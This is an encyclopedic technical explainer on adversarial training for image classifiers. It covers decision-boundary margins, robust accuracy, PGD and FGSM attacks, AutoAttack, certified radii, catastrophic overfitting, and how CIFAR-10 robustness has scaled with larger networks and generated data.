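# Adversarial training and the margins of individual points

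## What is a margin, and how does it measure robustness?

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks harder to fool. An ordinary image classifier can do well on new photographs and still misclassify one after someone alters its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. At each step of adversarial training, an algorithm searches for a small change to each training image that raises the network's error, and the network then trains on the altered image. Researchers have used adversarial training as the baseline for comparing other defences since the late 2010s.

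The margin of a correctly classified image is its distance to the nearest input where another class scores as high as the correct one. An attack must move the image at least that far to change its classification. Training lowers the average loss over many images, and that average does not include the margins. The loss and the margins often improve together, but their definitions do not guarantee it.

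### Classifiers, attacks and budgets

A classifier takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, and returns one score for each of $K$ classes. The scores $z^1(x), \dots, z^K(x)$ are called logits, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. Most experiments on adversarial training use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and lorries, with 10,000 of the photographs used as the test set. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so $d = 3{,}072$. Researchers usually rescale the colour values from 0–255 to 0–1.

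An attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to a correctly classified input $x$. If $\delta$ is small and the classifier gets $x + \delta$ wrong, then $x + \delta$ is an adversarial example. The size of $\delta$ is measured by a norm. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest norm the attacker may use. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the attacker may shift every colour value in an image by up to 8 of its 255 steps, or about 3% of the range.

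That is the customary $\ell_\infty$ budget on CIFAR-10. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, give 0.5 as its $\ell_2$ counterpart, and 4/255 as the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The two CIFAR-10 budgets describe different attackers. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 has an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget. A perturbation within the $\ell_2$ budget can change a single colour value by 0.5, about sixteen times the $\ell_\infty$ budget. A network that resists one attacker may therefore do poorly against the other. Among the 20 CIFAR-10 defences that Scionis and colleagues compared, the best under $\ell_\infty$ had been trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, but ranked in the bottom half under each of the three other norms tested.

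### The decision boundary and two kinds of margin

For an input whose true class is $y$, the logit margin is the true class's score minus the highest other score:

$$\phi(x) = z^y(x) - \max_{y' \neq y} z^{y'}(x).$$

It is positive when the classifier is right and zero when the true class ties with a rival for the top score. The inputs with $\phi(x) = 0$ form the decision boundary for class $y$. The margin of a correctly classified point is its distance to that boundary in a chosen norm:

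$$R(x) = \min_{\hat{x}} \|\hat{x} - x\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi(\hat{x}) = 0.$$

The $\hat{x}$ that attains the minimum is the closest boundary point. These definitions come from *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023). *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) defines the same quantity in terms of an attack, as the length of the "shortest successful perturbation". This length is zero for a point the classifier already misclassifies.

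*Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) defines the boundary more broadly, as the set of all points that have inputs with different predictions arbitrarily close to them. This definition also includes the surfaces between two wrong classes. It doesn't change the margin of a correctly classified point, because any path out of the true class's region first meets a tie between the true class and another class.

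People call both $\phi$ and $R$ "the margin", which is confusing because $\phi$ is a difference between outputs and $R$ is a distance between inputs. To see the difference, suppose an input has two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the scores are $2x_1 + 3x_2$ for class A and $1 - x_1 - x_2$ for class B. The point $(0.6, 0.8)$ belongs to class A. Its scores are 3.6 and −0.4, so its logit margin $\phi$ is 4. The decision boundary is the line $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 1$.

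For a straight boundary the distance has a closed form, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, made the basis of an attack: divide the logit margin by the norm of its gradient. The gradient here is $(3, 4)$, of length 5, so the $\ell_2$ margin is $4/5 = 0.8$. (For the $\ell_\infty$ margin the divisor is the sum of the absolute values, 7, and the answer is about 0.57.)

Multiplying every score by ten changes the scores to 36 and −4 and the logit margin to 40. The gradient also grows, to $(30, 40)$, which has length 50, so the distance to the line is still $40/50 = 0.8$. The line has not moved and no input has changed class, so an attacker's task is the same.

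In a two-class linear model, ranking points by logit margin also ranks them by distance to the boundary, because that distance is the logit margin divided by the size of the gradient, which is the same everywhere. In a deep network the gradient varies, so a point with a large logit margin can lie closer to the boundary than a point with a small one, as Xu and colleagues note.

### Robust accuracy as a count of margins

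Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test points that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy at budget $\epsilon$ is the share it still gets right under every perturbation of size up to $\epsilon$. These are the correctly classified points whose margins are greater than $\epsilon$.

To see why, take a correctly classified point with margin $R$ and consider the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around it. If $R > \epsilon$, the ball contains no tie between the true class and any other. A network's scores vary continuously, so moving from a right answer to a wrong one means passing through a tie, and hence every input in the ball gets the right answer. If $R \le \epsilon$, the ball contains the closest boundary point, and with ties going to the attacker the point is lost. Over $n$ test points, with $R = 0$ for those the classifier gets wrong anyway,

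$$\text{robust accuracy}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[R(x_i) > \epsilon],$$

where the symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives clean accuracy.

The drop in robust accuracy between two budgets is then the share of points with margins in between. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, one partly trained CIFAR-10 network had 75% clean accuracy and 42% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, measured with projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative attack that increases the loss while staying inside the allowed ball. So at least 33% of the images were vulnerable points, which the network classified correctly but with margins below the budget. These two accuracies don't show whether those margins were nearer 1/255 or 7/255, or whether the 42% that withstood the attack had margins well above 8/255.

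Measuring robust accuracy at many budgets $\epsilon$ gives a curve equal to one minus the cumulative distribution of the margins. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed looking at the whole curve instead of one point on it (they plot the error, so their curves rise). *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, recommends the same plot. It is easy to draw once every point has a distance, by sorting the distances and sweeping a threshold across them.

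Ranking classifiers at a single budget can be misleading, in principle quite badly. According to *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020), for any two separate sets of budgets, it is possible to construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and less robust at every budget in the second. These constructions are artificial, but the robustness curves of real classifiers also cross. When Scionis and colleagues re-ranked their 20 CIFAR-10 defences over a range of $\ell_2$ budgets, 17 of them moved by five places or more.

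The choice of norm can also change the shape of the margin distribution. For a linear classifier, switching norms multiplies every margin by the same factor, so it only stretches the horizontal axis. Göpfert and colleagues give a counterexample for curved boundaries, using a parabola and a set of points all at $\ell_2$ distance 1 from it. Every point can be misclassified at the same $\ell_2$ budget, but the $\ell_\infty$ margins vary, so the robustness curve has several steps.

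### Estimating a margin from above and from below

Finding $R$ exactly means minimising the distance to a very complex boundary. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that for ReLU networks, whose units output the larger of their input and zero, deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance of an input is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every instance of such a problem quickly.

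For some networks, the margin can still be computed exactly. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) wrote the network as a set of linear constraints, with a yes-or-no variable for each unit that could be either on or off inside the ball. Given enough time, a solver then returns an adversarial example or a proof that none exists. For one classifier of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1, they found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test samples and proved the rest safe. Repeating the computation while halving the interval of possible budgets gives the margin itself. For large networks with ordinary training, this takes too much computation, according to Croce and Hein (2019) in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, and in practice one gets a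 bound.

An attack gives an upper bound on $R$. If it finds a misclassified input at distance $D$ from $x$, the straight line between the two crosses the boundary, so $R \le D$. Minimum-distance attacks search for the smallest $D$. One of them, DeepFool, makes a linear approximation of the network at the current point, uses the division above to find the approximation's nearest boundary, moves there, and repeats until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtained perturbations with DeepFool that were on average about five times smaller than those of an earlier one-step attack, but DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the minimum.

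DeepFool moves towards the boundary without any mechanism to keep it near the original image. Croce and Hein designed the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) to fix this. FAB projects both the current point and the original image onto the approximate boundary, then moves to a weighted average of the two projections. Whenever it reaches a misclassified input, it steps a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues from there, so it moves along the boundary towards the original image. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant doesn't change FAB's output, which is a desirable property in a method for measuring distance.

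A third attack, DDN, adjusts the perturbation's direction and length separately, shortening the perturbation after a success and lengthening it after a failure. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) reports that on MNIST, DDN came within 5% of the older Carlini–Wagner attack's $\ell_2$ distances, using 100 iterations instead of 54,007.

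The margin can also be estimated without a search, which takes less computation. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) describes a training method that performs DeepFool's division once, at the clean image, and takes the result as the margin. This estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true margin, because the boundary may bend towards the image or away from it.

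Marro and Lombardi measured how loose the upper bounds are by computing exact distances for small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and comparing them with the best result from a pool of seven attacks. The pool overestimated the distance by 2.04% to 4.65% on average. This is encouraging, but it applies only to networks small enough to solve exactly and to the seven attacks combined. Single attacks sometimes drastically overestimated the distance in Croce and Hein's experiments.

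Lower bounds come from certificates, which are proofs that no adversarial example exists within some radius. The simplest certificate uses a Lipschitz constant $L$, a number such that moving the input by a distance $t$ moves the vector of scores by at most $Lt$. The difference between two scores then changes by at most $\sqrt{2}\,Lt$, so the prediction cannot change until $\sqrt{2}\,Lt$ reaches the logit margin $\phi(x)$. Hence $R \ge \phi(x) / (\sqrt{2} L)$ in the $\ell_2$ norm, the form that appears in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025). In the two-class example, $L$ is about 3.86, which certifies a radius of 0.73, compared with the true margin of 0.8. Multiplying the scores by ten multiplies both $L$ and the logit margin by ten, so the certified radius does not change. For a deep network, any $L$ that one can prove for the whole input space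 tends to be so large that the certified radius is too small to be of much use.

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by changing the classifier. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times and returns the class that the network picks most often. If the top class comes up with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, the certified $\ell_2$ radius is

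$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

as *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) states it, with $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and probabilities of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.32. The certificate covers the noisy majority vote, however, and gives no guarantee for the underlying network. It also holds only with high probability, as *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) acknowledges, since one has to estimate $p_A$ and $p_B$ by sampling.

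### AutoAttack

Most published robust accuracies for adversarially trained networks are measured with attacks, usually AutoAttack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack as a fixed ensemble that would not need tuning for each new defence. It contains two versions of PGD with step sizes set automatically, a version of FAB that targets specific wrong classes, and Square Attack, which uses the network's outputs but not its gradients. An image counts as robust if all four attacks fail within the budget $\epsilon$. AutoAttack thus tests whether $R \le \epsilon$ at one chosen $\epsilon$ and does not report $R$. On more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, it gave lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models.

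The scale of the scores caused some of these inflated figures. PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to increase it, but when the scores are very large, that gradient rounds to zero and the attack has no direction to move in. Croce and Hein showed this on a published CIFAR-10 defence, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD achieved little. When they divided the scores by a constant, which changes no decision or margin, the attack worked and the measured robustness dropped. One of AutoAttack's two PGD versions therefore maximizes a ratio of score differences, which stays the same when the scores are rescaled.

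An AutoAttack figure is an upper estimate of the true robust accuracy, and a stronger search could lower it. Scionis and colleagues tried to lower it with ensembles of minimum-distance attacks that used up to 12,000 passes through the network per image. On 13 defences that they had not used to build the ensembles, they measured robust accuracy 1.5 percentage points lower than AutoAttack did, on average, at the standard $\ell_2$ budgets. At the standard $\ell_\infty$ budgets, which most work on adversarial training uses, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points.

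## How does adversarial training work, step by step?

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make a network's average loss over the training images small. The loss $\ell$ is a number for each image that grows as the network's output gets worse. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class. Adversarial training keeps the average, but replaces each image's loss with the highest loss that an attacker can cause within the budget:

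$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \; \ell(x_i + \delta_i, y_i; \theta).$$

The inner maximum is the adversarial loss of point $i$. The attacker picks a separate perturbation $\delta_i$ for each image, but the network uses the same weights for all of them.

If $\ell$ were 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the objective would be the share of training points that an attacker can defeat, which is what a defender wants to reduce. But a small change in the weights usually doesn't change that share, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. Cross-entropy is a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss.

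### From one gradient step to a min-max problem

The method began with an observation about linear models. A linear score adds up many inputs, each multiplied by a weight, so many tiny changes can add up to a large one. Take the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image and weights of average size 0.01. Shifting every value by 8/255 in its most harmful direction moves the score by about 0.96. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work on them. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every input value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

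$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x, y; \theta)).$$

This is exactly the worst perturbation in the $\ell_\infty$ ball for logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, but an approximation for a deep network.

Goodfellow and colleagues then trained on an equal mix of the clean loss and the loss on FGSM examples, which they recomputed as the weights changed. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.25, the error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they instead trained on random noise of the same size as a control, the error stayed between 86% and 91%. Random noise mostly cancels out when a network sums over its inputs, so it rarely produces a hard training example.

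In *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) wrote the objective as a min-max problem, with a sum over the training points and one perturbation size for all of them. They trained only on perturbed inputs, but still found each perturbation with a single linear approximation.

The version that became standard comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They traced the min-max form back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work around 1940, and they replaced the single step with projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, climbs the loss here. Their main evidence that PGD is good enough came from starting it at 100,000 random points around the same image. The perturbations it found lay far apart, but their losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged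 that an isolated perturbation with a much higher loss could still exist, but the result suggests that it would be hard to find with gradient-based attacks.

### The training loop

For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, one update of the weights goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of training images, often 128.
2. For each image, draw a random starting perturbation, with every entry uniform between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
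3. Hold the weights fixed. Run the perturbed images forward through the network to get the loss, then backward to get its gradient with respect to the input.
4. Add $\alpha$ to each entry of the perturbation where the gradient is positive and subtract $\alpha$ where it is negative. The number $\alpha$ is the step size.
5. Project back into the allowed ball by clipping every entry to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. Clip the image itself to valid colour values.
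6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a fixed number of times, commonly ten.
7. Compute the average loss on the perturbed batch and make an ordinary gradient update of the weights.

Steps 3 to 5 amount to one formula (leaving out the clipping of colour values):

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \text{clip}_{[-\epsilon, \epsilon]}\left(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \ell(x + \delta^{(t)}, y; \theta)\right)\right).$$

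The step uses the sign of the gradient because its length is measured in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, derive it by finding the step of $\ell_\infty$ length at most $\alpha$ that most increases a linear approximation of the loss. Each entry can move by up to $\alpha$ regardless of the others, so each should move the full amount in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry. With an $\ell_2$ limit, the best step is along the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation if it has become too long.

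A typical setting on CIFAR-10 is ten steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, and 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST. Ten steps of 2/255 can move a colour value by 20/255, and the allowed range is 16/255 wide, so the attack can reach any corner of the ball from any starting point. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting the attack several times per batch, because each image gets a new random start every time it appears in training.

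The weight update in step 7 treats the perturbation as a constant, even though changing the weights would also change the attacker's best perturbation. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the attack finds the exact inner maximum, which PGD does not guarantee.

### Two attack steps by hand

Consider a classifier with two classes and an input of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Its logit margin is

$$\phi(x) = 0.5 - 4x_1 + 20x_1^2 - 2x_2.$$

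The training point is $(0, 0)$, so the perturbed input equals the perturbation. The budget is 0.3 and the step size is 0.2. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1 + e^{-\phi})$, which rises as $\phi$ falls, so the attacker raises the loss by lowering $\phi$. The slope of $\phi$ is $-4 + 40x_1$ in the first coordinate and $-2$ in the second.

Let the random start be $(-0.2, 0)$. The slopes there are $-12$ and $-2$. Both are negative, so increasing either coordinate lowers $\phi$, and the signed step adds 0.2 to each. The size of the slopes doesn't affect the step. The new perturbation is $(0, 0.2)$, which lies inside the ball, so the projection changes nothing.

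At $(0, 0.2)$ the slopes are $-4$ and $-2$, and the second step leads to $(0.2, 0.4)$. The second coordinate is now over the budget, and clipping it gives $(0.2, 0.3)$.

| Stage | Perturbation | Logit margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean point | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Random start | (−0.2, 0) | 2.1 | 0.116 |
| After step 1 | (0, 0.2) | 0.1 | 0.644 |
| After step 2 | (0.2, 0.3) | −0.1 | 0.744 |

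The logit margin is negative after the second step, so the attack has found an adversarial example, though not the worst one, which is $(0.1, 0.3)$ with a loss of 0.854. More steps of size 0.2 wouldn't reach that point, because the first coordinate would alternate between 0.2 and 0 and skip over 0.1, but a smaller step size would help.

FGSM does worse on this point. It starts at $(0, 0)$, where both slopes are negative, and takes one step of 0.3 to $(0.3, 0.3)$. The logit margin there is 0.5 and the loss is 0.474, the same as at the clean point, because the step jumped over the region where the loss is higher.

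The next step updates the weights, which here are the four coefficients of $\phi$. One gradient update at the perturbed input $(0.2, 0.3)$, with a learning rate of 0.1, raises the constant from 0.5 to about 0.552 and the coefficient of $x_2$ from $-2$ to about $-1.984$. The other two coefficients hardly change. The loss at the same input drops from 0.744 to 0.714.

### What the objective does with a point's margin

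The $\ell_\infty$ margin of this training point is 0.15, half the budget, because $\phi$ is zero at $(0.1, 0.15)$, which is 0.15 away, and at no closer point. The weight update above increases the margin to about 0.178. However, the training step never computed the margin. PGD returned a perturbation of length 0.3 and a loss of 0.744, and neither gives the distance to the boundary.

Scaling the scores also changes the loss but not the margin. Multiplying all four coefficients by ten would lower the loss at the clean point from 0.474 to 0.007 and raise the loss at $(0.2, 0.3)$ to 1.313.

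Adversarial training uses the same budget for every training point. With a budget of 0.3, the attack searches the whole ball of radius 0.3 around a point, whether that point is 0.01 or 0.29 from the boundary. The weight update then uses the loss at the input where the search ends, which may be well beyond the boundary. A point with a margin of 0.5 is already safe at this budget, but its cross-entropy is still above zero, so it still affects the weights.

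Finally, the objective averages the adversarial loss over points, so an update can lower the objective while raising the loss on some points. For example, if one point's loss falls from 1.0 to 0.3 and another's rises from 0.4 to 0.9, the average falls from 0.7 to 0.6.

### What it costs

Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, and the weight update needs one more of each. Ten-step PGD therefore needs eleven pairs of passes per batch, compared with one in ordinary training. There is no obvious way to share this work between images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that the maximum is inside the average, so each image has its own maximisation problem.

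Two early methods, both from 2019, reduce the computation needed for adversarial training. "Free" adversarial training uses the gradients from each backward pass to update both the perturbation and the weights. It goes over the same batch several times in a row and makes fewer passes over the dataset to compensate. YOPO confines most of the attack's computation to the network's first layer.

Going back to FGSM saves more computation. It needs two pairs of passes per batch, so an epoch (one pass over the training set) takes about as much computation as two epochs of ordinary training. Researchers had largely given up on it because networks trained this way often had no resistance to PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found in *Fast is better than free* that it could work if the single step started from a random perturbation instead of the clean image. With a step size of 10/255 at a budget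 of 8/255, their network reached about the same PGD accuracy as the free method. Training took 12 minutes, compared with 69 minutes for seven-step PGD using the same speed-ups, such as lower-precision arithmetic. The PGD-trained network was still more robust, by about five percentage points.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues also reported outright failures. When the step began at the clean image, or when they raised its size to 16/255, the finished network had a PGD accuracy of 0.00%. They named this catastrophic overfitting. It happens partway through training, often within a single epoch, while the network continues to resist the single-step attack used in training. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) explains that robust overfitting is a different problem, in which robust accuracy on test images declines gradually.

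In a CIFAR-10 run that Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded, PGD accuracy collapsed from 40.1% to zero around epoch 23, while FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then the two attacks had been almost equally strong, with the average PGD loss never more than 5% above the FGSM loss. FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the gradient is constant throughout the ball. At the collapse, the gradients at nearby points stopped being aligned, so a direction computed at the clean image was a poor guide to how the loss changed elsewhere in the ball.

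The small classifier above has the same defect. Its loss along $x_1$ peaks at 0.1, well inside the budget, so a full step overshoots the peak. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, saw this shape in real networks during a collapse, with the highest loss in the middle of the ball. Training against FGSM doesn't prevent this, since the perturbed inputs all lie near the edge and a network can lower its training loss by bending the loss surface between them and the original inputs. The labels may also provide a shortcut, because an FGSM perturbation depends on the image's true class and a network can learn to infer the class from the perturbation. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) develops a similar idea, treating the perturbation as a trigger, like the hidden patterns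 in backdoor attacks.

Wong and colleagues thought that random starts helped by making the perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this and found that random starts help because they make the perturbations shorter on average, and a linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. A plain FGSM step of 7/255 with no randomness reached 45.4% PGD accuracy, compared with 45.6% with a random start. The random start raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but the network still collapsed at 10/255. According to *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delays the collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70.

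Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty when the gradient at the clean image differs in direction from the gradient at a random point in the ball. It prevented collapse in their experiments, but it is slow because it requires differentiating through gradients.

Some training points are more likely than others to set off a collapse. Huang, Fan and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-10 training images by the size of their input gradients and trained networks on different parts of the list. As they increased the step size, the networks trained on large-gradient images collapsed first. Their method therefore gives each image its own step size, smaller where the gradient is large, but keeps the budget the same for all images.

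Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded a collapse in more detail by saving the weights of an FGSM-trained network every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout. On a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, PGD accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its value, but the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%. Minimising the training loss therefore did almost nothing to push the weights back towards the robust average.

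Of the validation images that had been robust, 16% failed at least 100 batches before the median one, and these tended to have small logit margins initially. Images failed in a similar order in a second, independently trained network, with a rank correlation of 0.48. This moderate correlation suggests that vulnerability depends partly on the image and not just on the training run.

### Recent attempts to cut the cost

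Fast methods are hard to compare because their inventors use different networks and training schedules. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, retrained more than 20 methods under one protocol. On CIFAR-10, PGD training took about 7,000 seconds and most single-step methods between 1,800 and 3,000. The best of these came within half a percentage point of the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training with averaged weights. One was LIET, a 2025 method that removes label information from the attack; it took 2,605 seconds. (Pan and Yao are among its designers.)

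Reliability varied much more than speed. A method called ELLE averaged 32% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs, which Pan and Yao interpret as a sign of catastrophic overfitting. GradAlign was stable, but it took 35,944 seconds on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of somewhat larger photographs, compared with 28,575 seconds for the PGD training it was meant to replace.

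To counter the instability, Pan checks PGD accuracy on held-out images after every epoch and resets the weights to their running average if accuracy has dropped more than eight points below its best. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with about two hours for PGD training. The reset fails on plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too, so Pan combined it with a single-step method that penalises differences between the outputs on clean and perturbed images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it. This is thin evidence, since only one of the four runs with the reset enabled ever triggered it, and Pan calculates that four successes are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

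Other work keeps the multi-step attack but uses it on fewer images. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses augmented copies of the training images to find the images around which the network is unstable. It runs PGD only on these, which make up 20% to 30% of each batch. The method matched or beat full PGD training on CIFAR-10 and two harder datasets, and came close on MNIST. If this holds more widely, standard training spends most of its attack steps on images that don't need them.

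In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) train without an attack. A ReLU network acts as a linear map (plus a constant) as long as the same units stay switched on, and the pattern of active units shows which input directions that map is most sensitive to. Johnson and Rim find these directions during the forward pass and penalise the network's response along them, which takes as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps. On MNIST, the trained network was as robust as one trained with three-step PGD for perturbations up to 2% of the image's own $\ell_2$ length. Beyond that it was less robust, because a larger perturbation switches units on or off and the linear description no longer applies.

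For large pre-trained models, memory can be as much of an obstacle as time. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) describes methods that freeze most of the weights and train only a small set of additional ones on the perturbed inputs. This saves memory in step 7 of the loop, but the attack still needs forward and backward passes through the whole network.

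## How much robustness does adversarial training deliver?

The most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack, classifies 93.6% of clean test images correctly and 75.28% under attack at the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports these figures in a comparison of 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. Unless AutoAttack missed some adversarial examples, about 75% of the test images have margins above 8/255. Another 18% are vulnerable points, and the network gets the remaining 6% wrong even without an attack. An ordinarily trained network scores close to zero under the same attack.

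### Larger networks and more images

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used adversarial training to reach 87.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD. The same architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on a network from this work and measured about 44% accuracy.

Mądry and colleagues expected adversarial training to work better on larger networks. An ordinary decision boundary only has to pass between the training points, while a robust one has to avoid a whole ball around each point, which takes a more complicated function. In their experiments, small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image, even though they classified images accurately after ordinary training.

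Later work combined larger networks with more training images. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) added about 500,000 photographs from the web, labeled by an ordinary classifier. Its network has a robust accuracy of 59.53%, according to RobustBench. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of data with a much larger network and reached 65.87%, a figure that *Auto-ART* (2026) also lists. Without the extra photographs, it reached about 57%.

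Gowal, Qin and colleagues also averaged the weights. Training runs as usual, but a second copy of the network stores a running average of the weights, and this second copy is used for testing and deployment. In a typical setting, each update keeps 99.5% of the old average and adds 0.5% of the new weights, so the average covers roughly the last 200 updates. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues found in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) that augmenting the training images, which had done little for robustness before, helped considerably when combined with weight averaging.

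They also replaced the outside photographs with a million images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10 itself. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) raised the number to 100 million in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*. With a better generator, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) needed only 50 million images to reach 70.69% in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. Generated images help even though the generator was trained only on the 50,000 photographs the classifier already had, because they give the classifier new points to train on instead of the same ones hundreds of times.

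The main steps on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 were as follows. In the network names, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width relative to a standard network.

| Year | Network | Images added to CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Wide ResNet | None | 87% | about 44% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | 500,000 photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 500,000 photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
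| 2021 | WideResNet-106-16 | 1 million generated | 88.5% | 64.6% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2024 | The same, with MeanSparse | 300 million generated | 93.6% | 75.3% |

MeanSparse, in the last row, modifies an already trained network to suppress small deviations of its internal features from their average values. This weakens the effect of a perturbation more than it hurts clean accuracy.

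### How far scale can go

The 73.7% network comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the resulting test loss:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

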